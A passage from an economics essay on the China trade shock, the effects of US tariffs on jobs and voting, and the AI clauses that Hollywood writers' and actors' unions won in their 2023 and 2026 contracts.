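British voters may have made a similar mistake about trade. Colantone and Stanig found that attitudes to immigration followed a region's exposure to Chinese imports more closely than its number of immigrants. *Two weeks ago today, Britain voted to leave the European Union. Why?* describes politicians who blamed immigrants for troubles that probably had little to do with immigration. This may slightly understate the role of immigration, because their published article (2018) reports that the Leave vote was higher where more immigrants had come from the countries that had recently joined the EU. Some voters may have been reacting to a real local change.

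Americans who blamed China for the loss of factory jobs were partly right. By the cautious estimate in *The China Syndrome*, imports explained about a fifth of the decline. Technology was another cause, and zones that started with more routine jobs, the kind most easily automated, lost factory employment faster even after Autor and colleagues accounted for Chinese competition. A furniture worker in a town like zone A could be right to blame imports, but a worker in another industry might be wrong to.

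Misdirected blame can speed up automation. If a government keeps out foreign workers, labour becomes scarcer and employers have more reason to buy machines. The bracero programme brought Mexican farm workers to the United States until the end of 1964, when the government ended it, partly to raise wages for Americans. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found in 2018 that farm wages then rose no faster in the states that had relied most on braceros than in other states. Growers adopted machines where suitable ones existed, as California tomato growers did with a mechanical harvester, and otherwise tended to grow less of the crop.

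All the evidence on how robots affect voting predates the wide use of generative AI, and it mostly concerns factory workers. The office workers most exposed to AI tend to be better educated and live in more prosperous places, so there is little reason to assume they would turn to the same parties as factory workers. They may also find it easier to identify why they lost work. An illustrator whose client starts using an image generator often knows exactly what replaced them, while a machinist laid off when orders fall may never learn that a rival firm bought robots.

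## The tariffs that followed, and whether they brought jobs back

Some of the anger in places hurt by Chinese imports turned into policy against those imports. In 2018 and 2019 the Trump administration raised the average US tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21.0%. A tariff taxes imports, so it acts on the same link in the feedback loop as machine-breaking, by making the replacement for local workers more expensive. The loop closes only if American firms then employ more people.

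China's exports took off after it gained permanent normal trade relations with the United States in 2000 and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) dates the levelling-off to 2010. The broad tariffs came in 2018, about 17 years after the surge began and eight years after it ended.

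Most of that time went on noticing the problem and organising a response. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that economists had expected displaced workers to move into other industries and regions, and that the severity of the local damage surprised both economists and policymakers. A candidate who promised broad tariffs did not win the presidency until 2016. Trump took office in January 2017, and the main tariffs on China began only about 18 months later, in July 2018.

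### Employment in the protected areas

The most thorough test of these tariffs is *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026). It compares the 722 commuting zones month by month up to the end of 2023, which gave firms five years to respond. A zone counts as heavily protected if many of its people worked in industries where the newly taxed imports had a large share of the American market. Autor and colleagues also measured each zone's exposure to retaliatory tariffs from China and other countries, and to the federal subsidies meant to compensate farmers for them. They adjusted for each zone's mix of broad sectors, its earlier employment trend and how hard the pandemic hit it.

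The estimates below are for average exposure, in percentage points. The employment rate is the share of working-age people with a job.

| Policy | Employment rate, 2018–2019 | Employment rate, 2018–2023 | Trump's share of the two-party vote, 2020 and 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US import tariffs | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.81 |
| Foreign retaliation | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Farm subsidies | +0.01 | +0.003 | +0.04 |

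By this estimate, the US tariffs added about 70 jobs in a zone with 100,000 people of working age, which is too few to distinguish from zero. The margin of error extends to a little over 200 jobs. Chinese competition had eliminated about 1,540 factory jobs in an average zone of that size between 2000 and 2019, according to *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, so even at the top of the range the tariffs would have offset about a seventh of the loss. The extra jobs were also mostly outside manufacturing.

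Like the earlier comparisons between zones, this one can't give a reliable national total. It could also miss factories that the tariffs drew to places that had none before, but when Autor and colleagues looked at whole industries, they found no employment gain either.

### Higher sales, little hiring

The tariffs reduced imports from the targeted countries, and other countries made up only a small part of the drop. Protected American industries sold more, but higher prices accounted for at least half of the increase. To the extent that firms produced more, they relied heavily on equipment, and their spending on machinery rose considerably more than their payrolls. Incomes in protected zones rose by about $157 per person a year during 2018 and 2019, but roughly two-thirds of that came from businesses and investments, not wages. The gain had faded by 2023.

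The machinery spending suggests that tariffs do not protect workers from displacement in general. By shielding firms from competition from workers abroad, tariffs gave them enough sales to justify buying machines. That investment is better for a town than a closed factory, but a new or enlarged plant may need far fewer people than the one that closed in 2003.

Tariffs also raise costs for the many factories that buy imported parts and materials. Flaaen and Pierce (2019), in *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, separated the effect of these higher costs from those of protection and foreign retaliation. They compared manufacturing industries at the 75th percentile of exposure to each of the three effects with industries at the 25th. In the more exposed industries, protection raised employment by 0.3%, but higher input costs cut it by 1.1% and retaliation by 0.7%, a net loss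 of about 1.4%.

That result is worse than the near-zero one for commuting zones, but Flaaen and Pierce studied only manufacturing and only the first months of the trade war, when retaliation was doing the most harm. When Autor and colleagues estimated the effect of input costs by tracing the tariffs through supply chains, they found some signs of job losses, but the size depended on how they set up the calculation. It is safer to conclude that the tariffs failed to create many factory jobs than that they destroyed many.

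### Washing machines

Manufacturers can avoid a tariff on one country by moving production to another, as washing machine makers did twice. In 2012 the United States put duties on washers from South Korea, and the manufacturers moved production to China. *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of U.S. Trade Policy* (Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot, 2020) found that American prices fell. After the United States put duties on Chinese washers in 2016, production moved again, to other countries. American washer workers gained little from either round of duties. Cloth-finishing had similarly moved from Wiltshire to Gloucestershire when the shearmen kept the gig mill out of Wiltshire.

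In 2018 the US government put a tariff on washers from nearly every country, so manufacturers could not easily avoid it by moving production to another foreign country. Samsung opened a factory in Newberry, South Carolina, and LG opened one in Clarksville, Tennessee. These plants and some hiring at Whirlpool, an American manufacturer, added nearly 1,800 jobs. Flaaen and colleagues found that washer prices rose by almost 12%. Dryer prices rose by as much, although the tariff did not cover dryers. People often buy the two together, so sellers could spread the increase over both.

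According to Econlife (2019), an economics blog, buyers paid an extra $1.542 billion in a year, and the Treasury collected $82 million in tariffs. The difference is a little over $800,000 a year for each job, many times what a factory worker earns. The figure would fall if competition among the new plants later lowered prices, and it leaves out any work the factories created for local suppliers. Still, the corrections would have to be very large to make the tariffs a cheap way to keep one person employed for a year.

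### Votes without jobs

The tariffs did much more for Trump's vote than for employment. By late 2019, people in protected zones were somewhat more favourable to the tariffs than people elsewhere, even after accounting for how their zone voted in 2016. They also became less likely to call themselves Democrats. In a zone with average exposure to the tariffs, Trump's vote share rose by 0.81 points, with a margin of error running from about 0.1 to 1.5 points.

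The protected industries were concentrated in swing states. Autor and colleagues calculate that without the trade war's effect on votes, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 but still won the presidency by carrying Pennsylvania by about 4,000 votes. Like their calculation for 2016, this assumes that nothing else about the campaign would have changed.

Two earlier studies found that foreign retaliation contributed to sizeable Republican losses in the 2018 midterm elections. China had aimed its tariffs at Republican farming areas, and farmers felt them before most of the subsidies arrived. The 2024 version of *Help for the Heartland?*, however, reported that protected areas became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Timing may partly explain the difference, since the 2018 vote came before the largest round of US tariffs.

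People rewarded the policy even though it brought them few jobs, and they don't seem to have thought it was working. Residents of protected zones were no more likely than others to say that their household income had improved. In a national poll in August 2019, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60% agreed that American consumers were paying for them and more than a third said that the tariffs hurt the United States more than China. Many of these voters seem to have valued the confrontation with China itself.

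In zones with above-average past exposure to Chinese imports, the trade war raised Trump's vote share by an estimated 1.07 points, against 0.46 points elsewhere. Autor and colleagues think voters responded most strongly where those imports had done the most damage. But the hard-hit zones also had more than twice as much tariff protection, which is enough to account for the gap, so the comparison doesn't show that their voters responded more strongly to the same tariff.

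Whatever the motive, the result changes how the loop works. In the loop described at the start, protest dies down because displacement has fallen. In this shorter loop, grievance leads to tariffs, which win votes, which lead to more tariffs, whether or not employment recovers. Sterman observes that every balancing loop has a goal, and if voters want a government that stands up to China, a tariff meets that goal on the day it takes effect. The politicians who imposed it then have good reason to impose more, even if no one was hired. President Biden left the tariffs largely in place, so the policy outlasted a change of party without having met its stated aim.

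### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

Trump went much further in his second term. In 2025 he used a 1977 emergency-powers law to impose a baseline tariff of 10% on imports from all trading partners, up to 25% on goods from Canada and Mexico, and up to 145% on certain Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. Importers sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law does not authorise tariffs, as Hickey (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*.

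The administration has since been rebuilding the programme under other laws. A temporary tariff applied until 24 July, when duties of mostly 10% to 12.5% on more than 80 countries replaced it. The Tax Policy Center, in *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs*, expected these to raise about half as much as the tariffs the Court had struck down. In late November the government proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, including a 20% rate for China. That rate could start in January 2027, according to AFP (2026) in *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China*.

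The average tariff rate was about 12% in November 2026, down from more than 14% before the ruling, according to Erica York of the Tax Foundation, cited in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026). York expected the new round of tariffs to bring the rate back close to its old level. She also counted more than 50 changes to the tariff system since the start of Trump's second term. The Chinese news organisation Caixin (财新网, 2026) reports that the US government has had to refund nearly half of its tariff revenue for the 2026 fiscal year.

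This instability weakens whatever effect tariffs might have on jobs. Buyers pay the higher price immediately, but a factory takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, so a firm will hesitate to build one if it depends on a tariff that a court or the next president may remove.

Factory employment has recovered a little. It rose by 117,000 between its low in December 2025 and November 2026, according to official figures in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026). In November, factories added 13,000 jobs while the economy as a whole lost 6,000 (Smith, 2026, *November Jobs Report*). The White House also says factory construction has added nearly 112,000 jobs since Trump returned to office (EconoTimes, 2026, *White House Says U.S. Manufacturing Added 72,000 Jobs in 2026*). If those factories open, they could add permanent jobs.

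The economist Menzie Chinn doubts that manufacturing employment has recovered. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (Chinn, 2026), he compares the official figures, which show an increase, with those of the payroll company ADP, which are essentially flat. Even in the official data, employment of production workers has barely recovered, so much of the increase must be among managers, engineers and office staff rather than the workers the tariffs were supposed to help.

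The timing does not settle much either. Factory jobs were at their lowest after most of a year of very high tariffs, and rose in the year that the Supreme Court struck down many of those tariffs. Supporters can reply that investment takes time to produce jobs. Nobody has yet estimated these tariffs' effect on jobs, as Autor and colleagues did for the earlier ones, so the 117,000 jobs can't be credited to any one cause. Even if the tariffs created all of them, that would be less than a tenth of the 1.53 million factory jobs lost to the China shock, by the cautious estimate.

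### Places recover, workers mostly don't

Even if tariffs had brought back every factory, they would have come too late for most of the former workers. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* followed the exposed zones until 2019, nine years after imports levelled off, and found that factory employment, the overall employment rate and income per person were all still lower than they would have been without the shock. After allowing generously for what households had saved on cheaper goods, Autor and colleagues still concluded that a substantial share of zones had become poorer in absolute terms.

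The later study, *Places versus people*, used records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the exposed places gained more than enough jobs outside manufacturing to replace the factory jobs they had lost, but a smaller share of their residents had work. This was because former factory workers mostly stayed where they were, many without jobs, while other people filled the new positions. According to the 2025 working-paper version, nearly all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs in these areas.

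The new jobs were largely in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics, and they tended to pay less. Women, graduates and members of minority groups took a disproportionate share. Factory workers without a degree, especially those already on low pay, were the most likely to end up with lower wages or no job.

By the time the main tariffs began, the workers they were meant to protect were near retirement, and the workforce around them had changed. A furniture worker who was 45 when China joined the World Trade Organization, for example, was by then 62. A new furniture plant would probably have hired someone younger, who might otherwise have worked in a shop or clinic. That may be an improvement for the younger worker and the town, but it does not undo the older worker's loss.

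Bringing back a factory is also harder than saving one. A running factory needs only enough orders to stay open. After it closes, the owner sells the machines, the suppliers lose their main customer and the skilled workers scatter. A tariff high enough to keep an old plant open may therefore be much too low to get a new one built.

### What earlier protection might have done

The best argument for tariffs is that if the trouble with the 2018 tariffs was that they came after the jobs were lost, tariffs in 2001 might have worked much better.

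Before 2000 the United States already charged low tariffs on Chinese goods, but Congress had to renew them every year, and the rates would have jumped if it had refused. Permanent normal trade relations removed that risk. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found in 2016 that American factory employment then fell most in the industries where tariffs could have risen the most, even though the tariffs themselves had hardly changed. The possibility of higher tariffs had apparently been discouraging American firms from moving production to China, much as uncertainty about the law and fear of trouble seem to have held back the use of shearing frames in Yorkshire until 1809.

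Suppose keeping this threat in place, or adding a moderate tariff, had delayed the whole loss by five years. Acemoglu and his co-authors estimate that at least 2 million jobs were lost by 2011, so the delay would have saved at least 10 million job-years. A slower decline could also have happened partly through retirement, with fewer young people entering the threatened trades. Polanyi saw the same kind of benefit in slowing enclosure.

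Ten million is an upper limit, however, and the true number is probably much lower. Factories would have lost some of those jobs to machines or to other countries anyway. After the washing-machine duties of 2012, production quickly moved to a country the duties did not cover, and companies could easily have avoided a tariff on China alone in the same way. China would presumably have retaliated, and American households would have missed years of cheaper goods. Germany lost fewer jobs to Chinese competition without a trade war, because its exports to China grew strongly, but few countries could have done the same.

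The tariffs that the government proposed in November 2026 can also be defended as preventive. USTR (2026), the office of the US Trade Representative, justifies them by saying that China and 13 other economies have built more factory capacity than their markets need, which threatens industries that still exist in the United States. If that is right, the tariffs would at least come before the loss this time. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, accepts that excess capacity is a global problem but argues that these tariffs will make it harder to solve. A preventive tariff works best when it is narrow, predictable and early, but the present tariffs cover most of American trade and change every few weeks.

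### Aid for farmers and for factory workers

Governments can also compensate people without trying to save their jobs, and the United States did this quickly during the trade war. China retaliated against American farm goods in 2018, and the first payments to farmers went out that September. By early 2020, farmers had received more than $23 billion. The payments were poorly targeted, since wheat growers in North Dakota and Montana received large subsidies even though retaliation had hardly affected them. But the payments measurably supported employment in farming areas.

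Factory workers who lost their jobs to imports never received anything like the farmers' $23 billion, which would have come to about $15,000 for each of the 1.53 million displaced. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme meant for them, grew very little in the places exposed to import competition. The farmers' losses had a clear cause in a trade war the president had started himself, and farmers had strong organisations and votes he needed. The factory workers' losses built up over a decade, and no single decision in Washington was obviously to blame.

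It is still uncertain what would have helped displaced workers most. In an interview with Brookings about *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Hanson suggested higher unemployment benefits and tax credits for low earners in the affected areas, along with training designed for the region and advice for the remaining employers. Aid to an area is easy to direct, but the worker records suggest that much of it would now go to people who arrived after the factories closed. Aid to individuals would reach the people who bore the loss, wherever they live now. The economist Benjamin Hyman found in 2018 that workers who were accepted for retraining under Trade Adjustment Assistance earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers who were turned down. In July 2022 Congress allowed the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers to expire.

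## The 2023 Hollywood strikes and what their AI clauses have done since

The broad US tariffs on China came roughly 17 years after the surge in imports began. Hollywood's unions reacted to AI much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by late September 2023 film and television writers had a contract that restricted how studios could use such programs. Actors had one six weeks later. Few writers or actors could have lost work to generative AI by then, so the unions were reacting mainly to displacement they expected.

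Both unions could move this quickly because their contracts happened to expire in the spring and summer of 2023. They were already preparing to fight over pay.

### How the unions bargain

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) consists of two allied unions, West and East. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors, stunt performers, broadcasters and others. The WGA and SAG-AFTRA each negotiate a contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services together. Each contract sets minimum pay and conditions, usually for three years, and successful writers and performers negotiate better terms for themselves. The unions generally can't strike over a contract's terms while it is in force.

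An industry-wide contract deals with a problem that defeated the Nottingham knitters in 1811, when hosiers who paid the agreed price lost business to those who didn't. A studio that accepts limits on AI knows that its main rivals have too, but foreign producers and small companies that never signed can still undercut it.

The strikes put pressure on the studios because the strikers were hard to replace. Most experienced writers and actors belong to the unions, and the WGA threatens to bar any outsider who takes a striker's work from joining later. When writers walk out, late-night comedy shows stop almost immediately, and scripted series stop as finished scripts run out. An actors' strike halts most filming at once, because studios cannot finish a half-shot film with a different lead. Striking actors also stop promoting films that are ready for release.

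Studios can hold out for months, though. They have old shows to release and productions abroad, and they save money on the filming that stops. In July 2023 Netflix raised its forecast of that year's free cash flow from $3.5 billion to at least $5 billion, partly because of the strikes.

### What the strikes cost and what they were about

The writers' strike lasted 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), and writers could return to work on 27 September. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, called its strike on 13 July and suspended it on 9 November after 118 days, according to its message to members. The writers' and actors' unions had last been on strike together in 1960.

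Kevin Klowden of the Milken Institute, a think tank, estimated the economic damage at about $5 billion by September, a rough figure that includes lost business for caterers, drivers and other suppliers. Writers' losses are better documented. TheWrap's *Writers' Earnings Plunged 32% After WGA Strike, Decline of 'Peak TV'* cites the guild's annual report, which puts their 2023 earnings at $1.29 billion, $603 million less than in 2022. Some of that drop would have happened without a strike, because studios were already ordering fewer shows.

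The WGA valued its new contract at $233 million a year and the studios' last offer before the strike at $86 million. Over three years, the difference is $441 million, which is less than the drop in writers' earnings in 2023 alone. Higher minimums carry over into later contracts, so the strike could eventually pay for itself, but only for writers who keep working.

AI was not the main reason the writers walked out. Two months before the strike, the Los Angeles Times' *Despite streaming boom, median writer pay has fallen in last decade* (2023) reported the guild's complaint that writer-producers' median weekly pay had fallen 23% over a decade, adjusted for inflation. Writers blamed streaming, which had brought shorter seasons and smaller staffs. The guild's magazine, *Written By*, calls AI "a factor" in the strike.

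AI mattered more to the actors. Their union accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors for one day's pay and then use the scans forever. The AMPTP denied it.

Still, the writers made ambitious demands about AI. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, they wanted a contract that barred AI from writing or rewriting scripts, serving as source material or learning from their work. Before the strike, the studios had rejected these demands and offered annual meetings about technology instead. The strike therefore changed the AI terms a great deal, but the writers would probably have gone on strike over pay anyway. A union whose only grievance was AI might have had more trouble keeping its members out for five months.

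### What the writers won in 2023

Article 72 of WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), the text of the agreement, establishes that a generative AI system is not a writer and that its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for what writers produce. These definitions affect pay.

Under Article 72, a studio can still generate a screenplay with AI and hire a writer to improve it, but it must pay the writer at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra amount due when a writer starts with no assigned material. Without the article, the studio might have paid only for a rewrite, which costs less than an original script. The AI draft also cannot reduce the writer's credit.

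Companies must tell writers when material they give them comes from AI. They can't make writers use a program such as ChatGPT to write, but they can require other software, such as a plagiarism detector. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, and the result counts as the writers' own work.

A good deal stayed permitted:

- Studios may generate scripts, outlines and ideas.
- A writer who is willing to use AI may work faster, so a studio may need fewer writers.
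- The contract leaves open whether studios may train AI on scripts, with both sides reserving their legal rights.

Another part of the contract may protect more jobs, though it doesn't mention AI. It set minimum staffs for many television series, from three writers on the shortest seasons to six on the longest, except on shows that one person writes alone. A studio can't cut a staff below the minimum, however productive AI makes each writer.

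Copyright law also discourages studios from replacing writers completely. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. A studio that released a film from a purely machine-written script might be unable to stop others from copying the script. Studios would have had reason to keep human writers even without Article 72, so it is hard to tell how much of their caution comes from it.

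### What the actors won in 2023

The actors' contract distinguishes a digital replica, a computer-made likeness of the voice or body of a real performer, from a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that looks like an actor but copies no particular person. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) sets these main rules:

| What the producer wants to do | What the producer must do |
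| --- | --- |
| Scan an actor hired for a film | Give 48 hours' notice where possible, get written consent and usually pay for the time |
| Use the replica in new scenes of that film | Get consent to a described use and pay for the days the actor would have worked |
| Use the replica in another film | Get separate consent, normally after hiring, and negotiate a fee |
| Make a replica of an actor who is not in the film | Get consent and negotiate a fee, with no minimum |
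| Put a synthetic performer in a human role | Notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any" |

The second rule removes much of the saving. A producer who hires an actor for one day and has a replica do four more days of work must pay for five days. But the producer estimates the number of days, and actors on the highest flat fees get nothing extra.

Producers don't need consent for satire, for some biographical films, or when a scene stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The 2023 rules also let them alter an actor's voice and lip movements for a foreign-language version without asking. An actor or the union can take a violation to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, but the arbitrator can only award money and can't stop the film.

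The actor Matthew Modine objected that producers could make consent "a condition of employment", according to WSWS (2023), a socialist news site that opposed the deal. He was right about the film an actor is being hired for, because a producer can ask for consent in the job offer and an unknown actor is in a poor position to refuse. Modine also said the employer could then reuse the likeness however it chose, but use in another film requires a new and specific agreement. About 78% of those voting approved the contract, compared with 99% in the writers' vote.

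Consent and pay rules protect jobs only indirectly, but one clause explicitly protects jobs for background actors. The contract raised the number of background actors a producer must hire on union terms from 22 to 25 a day in television and from 57 to 85 in film, where a scene needs that many. Producers can't use replicas to avoid hiring those people. They can fill the rest of a stadium crowd with replicas, or copy and paste footage of the same crowd, as they did before AI.

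The contract's protection was weakest against synthetic performers, which DLA Piper (2023) called a key area that the contract had not addressed. The union had a right to be told about them and to ask for payment, but it could not refuse their use.

### The contracts of 2026

The next round of contract talks, in 2026, was calm, and a walkout never seemed likely. The writers reached a deal after less than a month of talks (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*) and ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA East, 2026, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP*). Actors approved their contract in June with more than 90% of the vote, though only about 19% of eligible members voted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

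Health insurance was a main concern for the writers. According to the WGA, fewer jobs and rising medical costs had strained the guild's health fund, and the new contract should bring it at least $321 million over four years. In return, members will pay more and must earn more to qualify. The writers therefore used much of their bargaining power to cope with the loss of work they had already suffered.

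The writers kept all their 2023 AI terms and gained a right to written notice when a company licenses their work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but it can't insist on payment or block the licence.

Actors gained a similar right, but it is narrow. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), notice is due only if an unaffiliated company pays for the performances and uses them to train a system open to the public. In 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on its film library for Lionsgate's own use. An arrangement like that would probably not require notice.

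The actors' other AI gains mostly closed gaps in the 2023 terms. A replica made from ordinary film footage now has the same protection as one made from a scan. Independently made replicas have a minimum fee, and producers need an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan. From July 2027, new productions will need an actor's consent to use a replica for dubbing. During a strike, producers can't use a replica for work that needs the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse. Using replicas for such work would weaken the strike.

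Directors settled without a strike in both bargaining rounds. Their 2023 contract specified that AI is not a person and cannot take over members' duties. They ratified a new four-year agreement on 26 June 2026. *DGA Membership Ratifies New Contract by Overwhelming Margin* (Nolan and Hollander, 2026) mentions "a period of profound change" but no AI terms.

All these contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The unions' next chance to strike over AI in film and television will come in 2030, unless the studios reopen the contracts earlier. The three-year cycle helped the unions react quickly to ChatGPT, and they have now accepted a longer delay while the technology is changing quickly.

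### The "Tilly tax"

In September 2025 the producer Eline Van der Velden presented Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer, and said that talent agencies were interested. SAG-AFTRA condemned the project. As the 2026 talks approached, people expected the union to demand that producers who used a synthetic performer pay the amount a human actor would have earned for the role into a fund. The idea became known as the Tilly tax.

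This payment is attractive because it removes the saving from replacing an actor. In an invented example, an actor costs $10,000 and a synthetic version costs $1,000, so the producer saves $9,000 by using the synthetic version. With the payment, the synthetic version costs $11,000, so the producer would use it only for some reason other than saving the actor's wage.

The studios refused. Two studio sources in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* call the payment a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. That also suggests the payment would have cost them little at first, so they may have cared more about keeping open the option of using synthetic performers.

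The union instead got a rule in which producers declare that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film, compared with both a real actor in person and a digital replica of one. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks this leaves few acceptable uses, since a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic performer can. If the union disagrees with a producer, it can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than the actor's pay.

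Crabtree-Ireland expects a case to take about a month, a delay that would itself hurt a producer with a shooting schedule. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so the strength of the rule depends on arbitrators. If an award were twice the actor's pay and the union won half its cases, the expected cost to a producer would equal the Tilly tax. If awards were lower or the union rarely won, the rule would be weaker. Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty will deter companies in the meantime, as doubts about the law seem to have done in Yorkshire before 1809.

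Advertisers had already agreed to terms closer to the payment. SAG-AFTRA says the 2025 commercials contracts contain provisions that "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers". A replica's performance costs one and a half times the normal session fee. This set rate makes the cost predictable, and the union doesn't have to win an argument about artistic value.

A payment has limits too. It cancels the saving on the actor's wage but not the savings on travel, costumes, reshoots or the crew, which could eventually be larger. It also goes to a fund, so if producers pay it routinely, actors receive compensation while the roles disappear.

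### Jobs and earnings since the strikes

Hollywood work has fallen sharply since 2022. *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes* (TheWrap) reports a Writers Guild of America study that found television writing jobs dropped by 1,319 in the 2023–24 season, to 1,819. The guild's employment snapshot (WGA) also shows fewer screenwriters at work. For Los Angeles, the best measure is the number of shoot days, or days of filming on location, which the permit office FilmLA counts.

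| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Television writing jobs, 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons | 3,138 | 1,819 | −42% |
| Screenwriters working, first nine months of 2022 and 2024 | 1,947 | 1,651 | −15% |
| Shoot days in Los Angeles, 2022 and 2023 | 36,792 | 24,873 | −32% |
| Shoot days in Los Angeles, 2022 and 2025 | 36,792 | 19,694 | −46% |

The decline lasted well beyond the strikes. In 2025, 27% fewer members of the WGA's western branch reported earnings than at the peak three years earlier, according to *TV & Film Scribes Aren't Spinning A Tale This Time*, WorldPing's summary of a Deadline article. Los Angeles has lost about a quarter of its entertainment jobs since 2022, according to Otis College of Art and Design research cited by WSWS (2026). Filming there fell another 3.3% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

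Actors have fared badly as well. *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance* (Fuster, 2026) reports that by October 2026 many were struggling to pay union dues and qualify for health cover. The American film and sound recording industries shed 3,600 jobs in June, according to *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026), though a single month's figure may simply reflect when a few large productions finished.

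### How much of the decline is due to AI

AI probably caused little of the decline in Hollywood production up to 2024. Streaming services had spent heavily to attract subscribers, but investors began to demand profits in 2022, after Netflix reported losing subscribers. The number of scripted series for adults on American television and streaming fell from 599 in 2022 to 516 in 2023, according to the cable network FX. Cable channels were also losing viewers and cutting their own shows.

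The guild's figures allow a rough test of whether AI is replacing writers, which should reduce the number of writing jobs per series. In the 2023–24 season there were 37% fewer series and 42% fewer writing jobs, so jobs per series fell by only about 8%. Nearly all of the jobs were lost because studios made fewer shows. Writing staffs were already shrinking before ChatGPT, so even the 8% drop may not be due to AI.

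The film figures are harder to interpret. The number of working screenwriters fell by 15% while the number of films released held steady, which is consistent with AI displacing writers. But films can take years to reach cinemas, so many of the 2024 releases were written before ChatGPT. Studios may also have been paying for fewer scripts that they would never film.

Work has also left Los Angeles. Studios have moved productions to Britain, Canada, Australia, Georgia and New York to cut costs and collect subsidies. Britain, for example, refunds roughly a quarter of qualifying spending. Spending on film and high-end television production there rose 31% to £5.6 billion in 2024, from a 2023 total that the American strikes had depressed.

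I would treat the strikes as one contributor to the slump, though nobody has measured how much they contributed. They raised the cost of American labour, but a 7% rise in actors' minimum pay is small next to a refund of a quarter of the budget, and productions had been moving abroad for decades. The long shutdown may also have helped studios discover how few new shows they needed. The guild itself blamed the lost jobs partly on the studios' "prolonged unwillingness" to settle.

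Income from reruns and streaming is a poor measure of AI's effect, because it depends on older shows as well as new ones and can fall even if AI has replaced nobody. Writers' streaming residuals, the payments they get when a service shows their work, fell from $346.6 million in 2024 to $330.7 million in 2025, their first annual drop, according to Фильм Про's *Конец потокового Клондайка*, a Russian trade report based on Variety's coverage.

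AI may have had a larger effect since 2024, because the models have become much better. Employment totals can't show whether it has, because jobs fall about as much when AI lets four people do the work of five as when a studio cuts its budget by a fifth.

### AI on screen, and few public disputes

Studios use generative AI in finished productions. Netflix used it for a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* in 2025, and its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said the sequence took a tenth of the usual time. He also said the show could not have afforded the sequence without AI. If so, the AI may not have replaced anyone on that production. *The Brutalist* (2024) used AI to refine the actors' Hungarian pronunciation, and the biblical series *House of David* (2025) used it for dozens of shots.

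AI did not replace a credited writer or a leading actor in any of these examples. That fits the clauses' purpose, but it also fits the studios' statement in 2026 that they had not yet used synthetic performers. Effects are also easier for AI than a leading role, so the pattern might have been the same without the clauses.

Public disputes under the film and television clauses have been rare. On its AI page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, the WGA promises strong enforcement and lists court briefs, lobbying and a 2024 letter urging seven studio heads to act against AI companies that use scripts without permission, but no grievance or arbitration over Article 72. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the clauses work, because writers may not know when a studio has broken the rules and unions often settle grievances privately.

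Nobody can yet give a credible estimate of the job-years these clauses have saved. I suspect the number is small so far, mainly because studios had little immediate use for what the clauses restrict. The clauses could matter much more if synthetic performers and machine-written scripts become good enough for studios to want them.

### Effects, animation, dubbing and games

Workers outside the two unions' main contracts have weaker protection. The AI limits in both 2023 contracts don't cover the "traditional AI" that studios already used in visual effects, and most American effects artists had no union to negotiate limits on generative AI. A sequence like the one in *El Eternauta* can leave effects artists with less work without breaching the writers' or actors' contracts.

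Animation artists do have a union, but their 2024 contract mostly provides for notice and consultation and lets employers require them to use AI. The research firm CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives in late 2023, and three-quarters said AI had already helped their division eliminate, reduce or combine jobs. The Animation Guild helped commission the survey, and executives' impressions are a poor measure of how many people lost work. Still, the result suggests AI was affecting jobs in these fields earlier than in scriptwriting.

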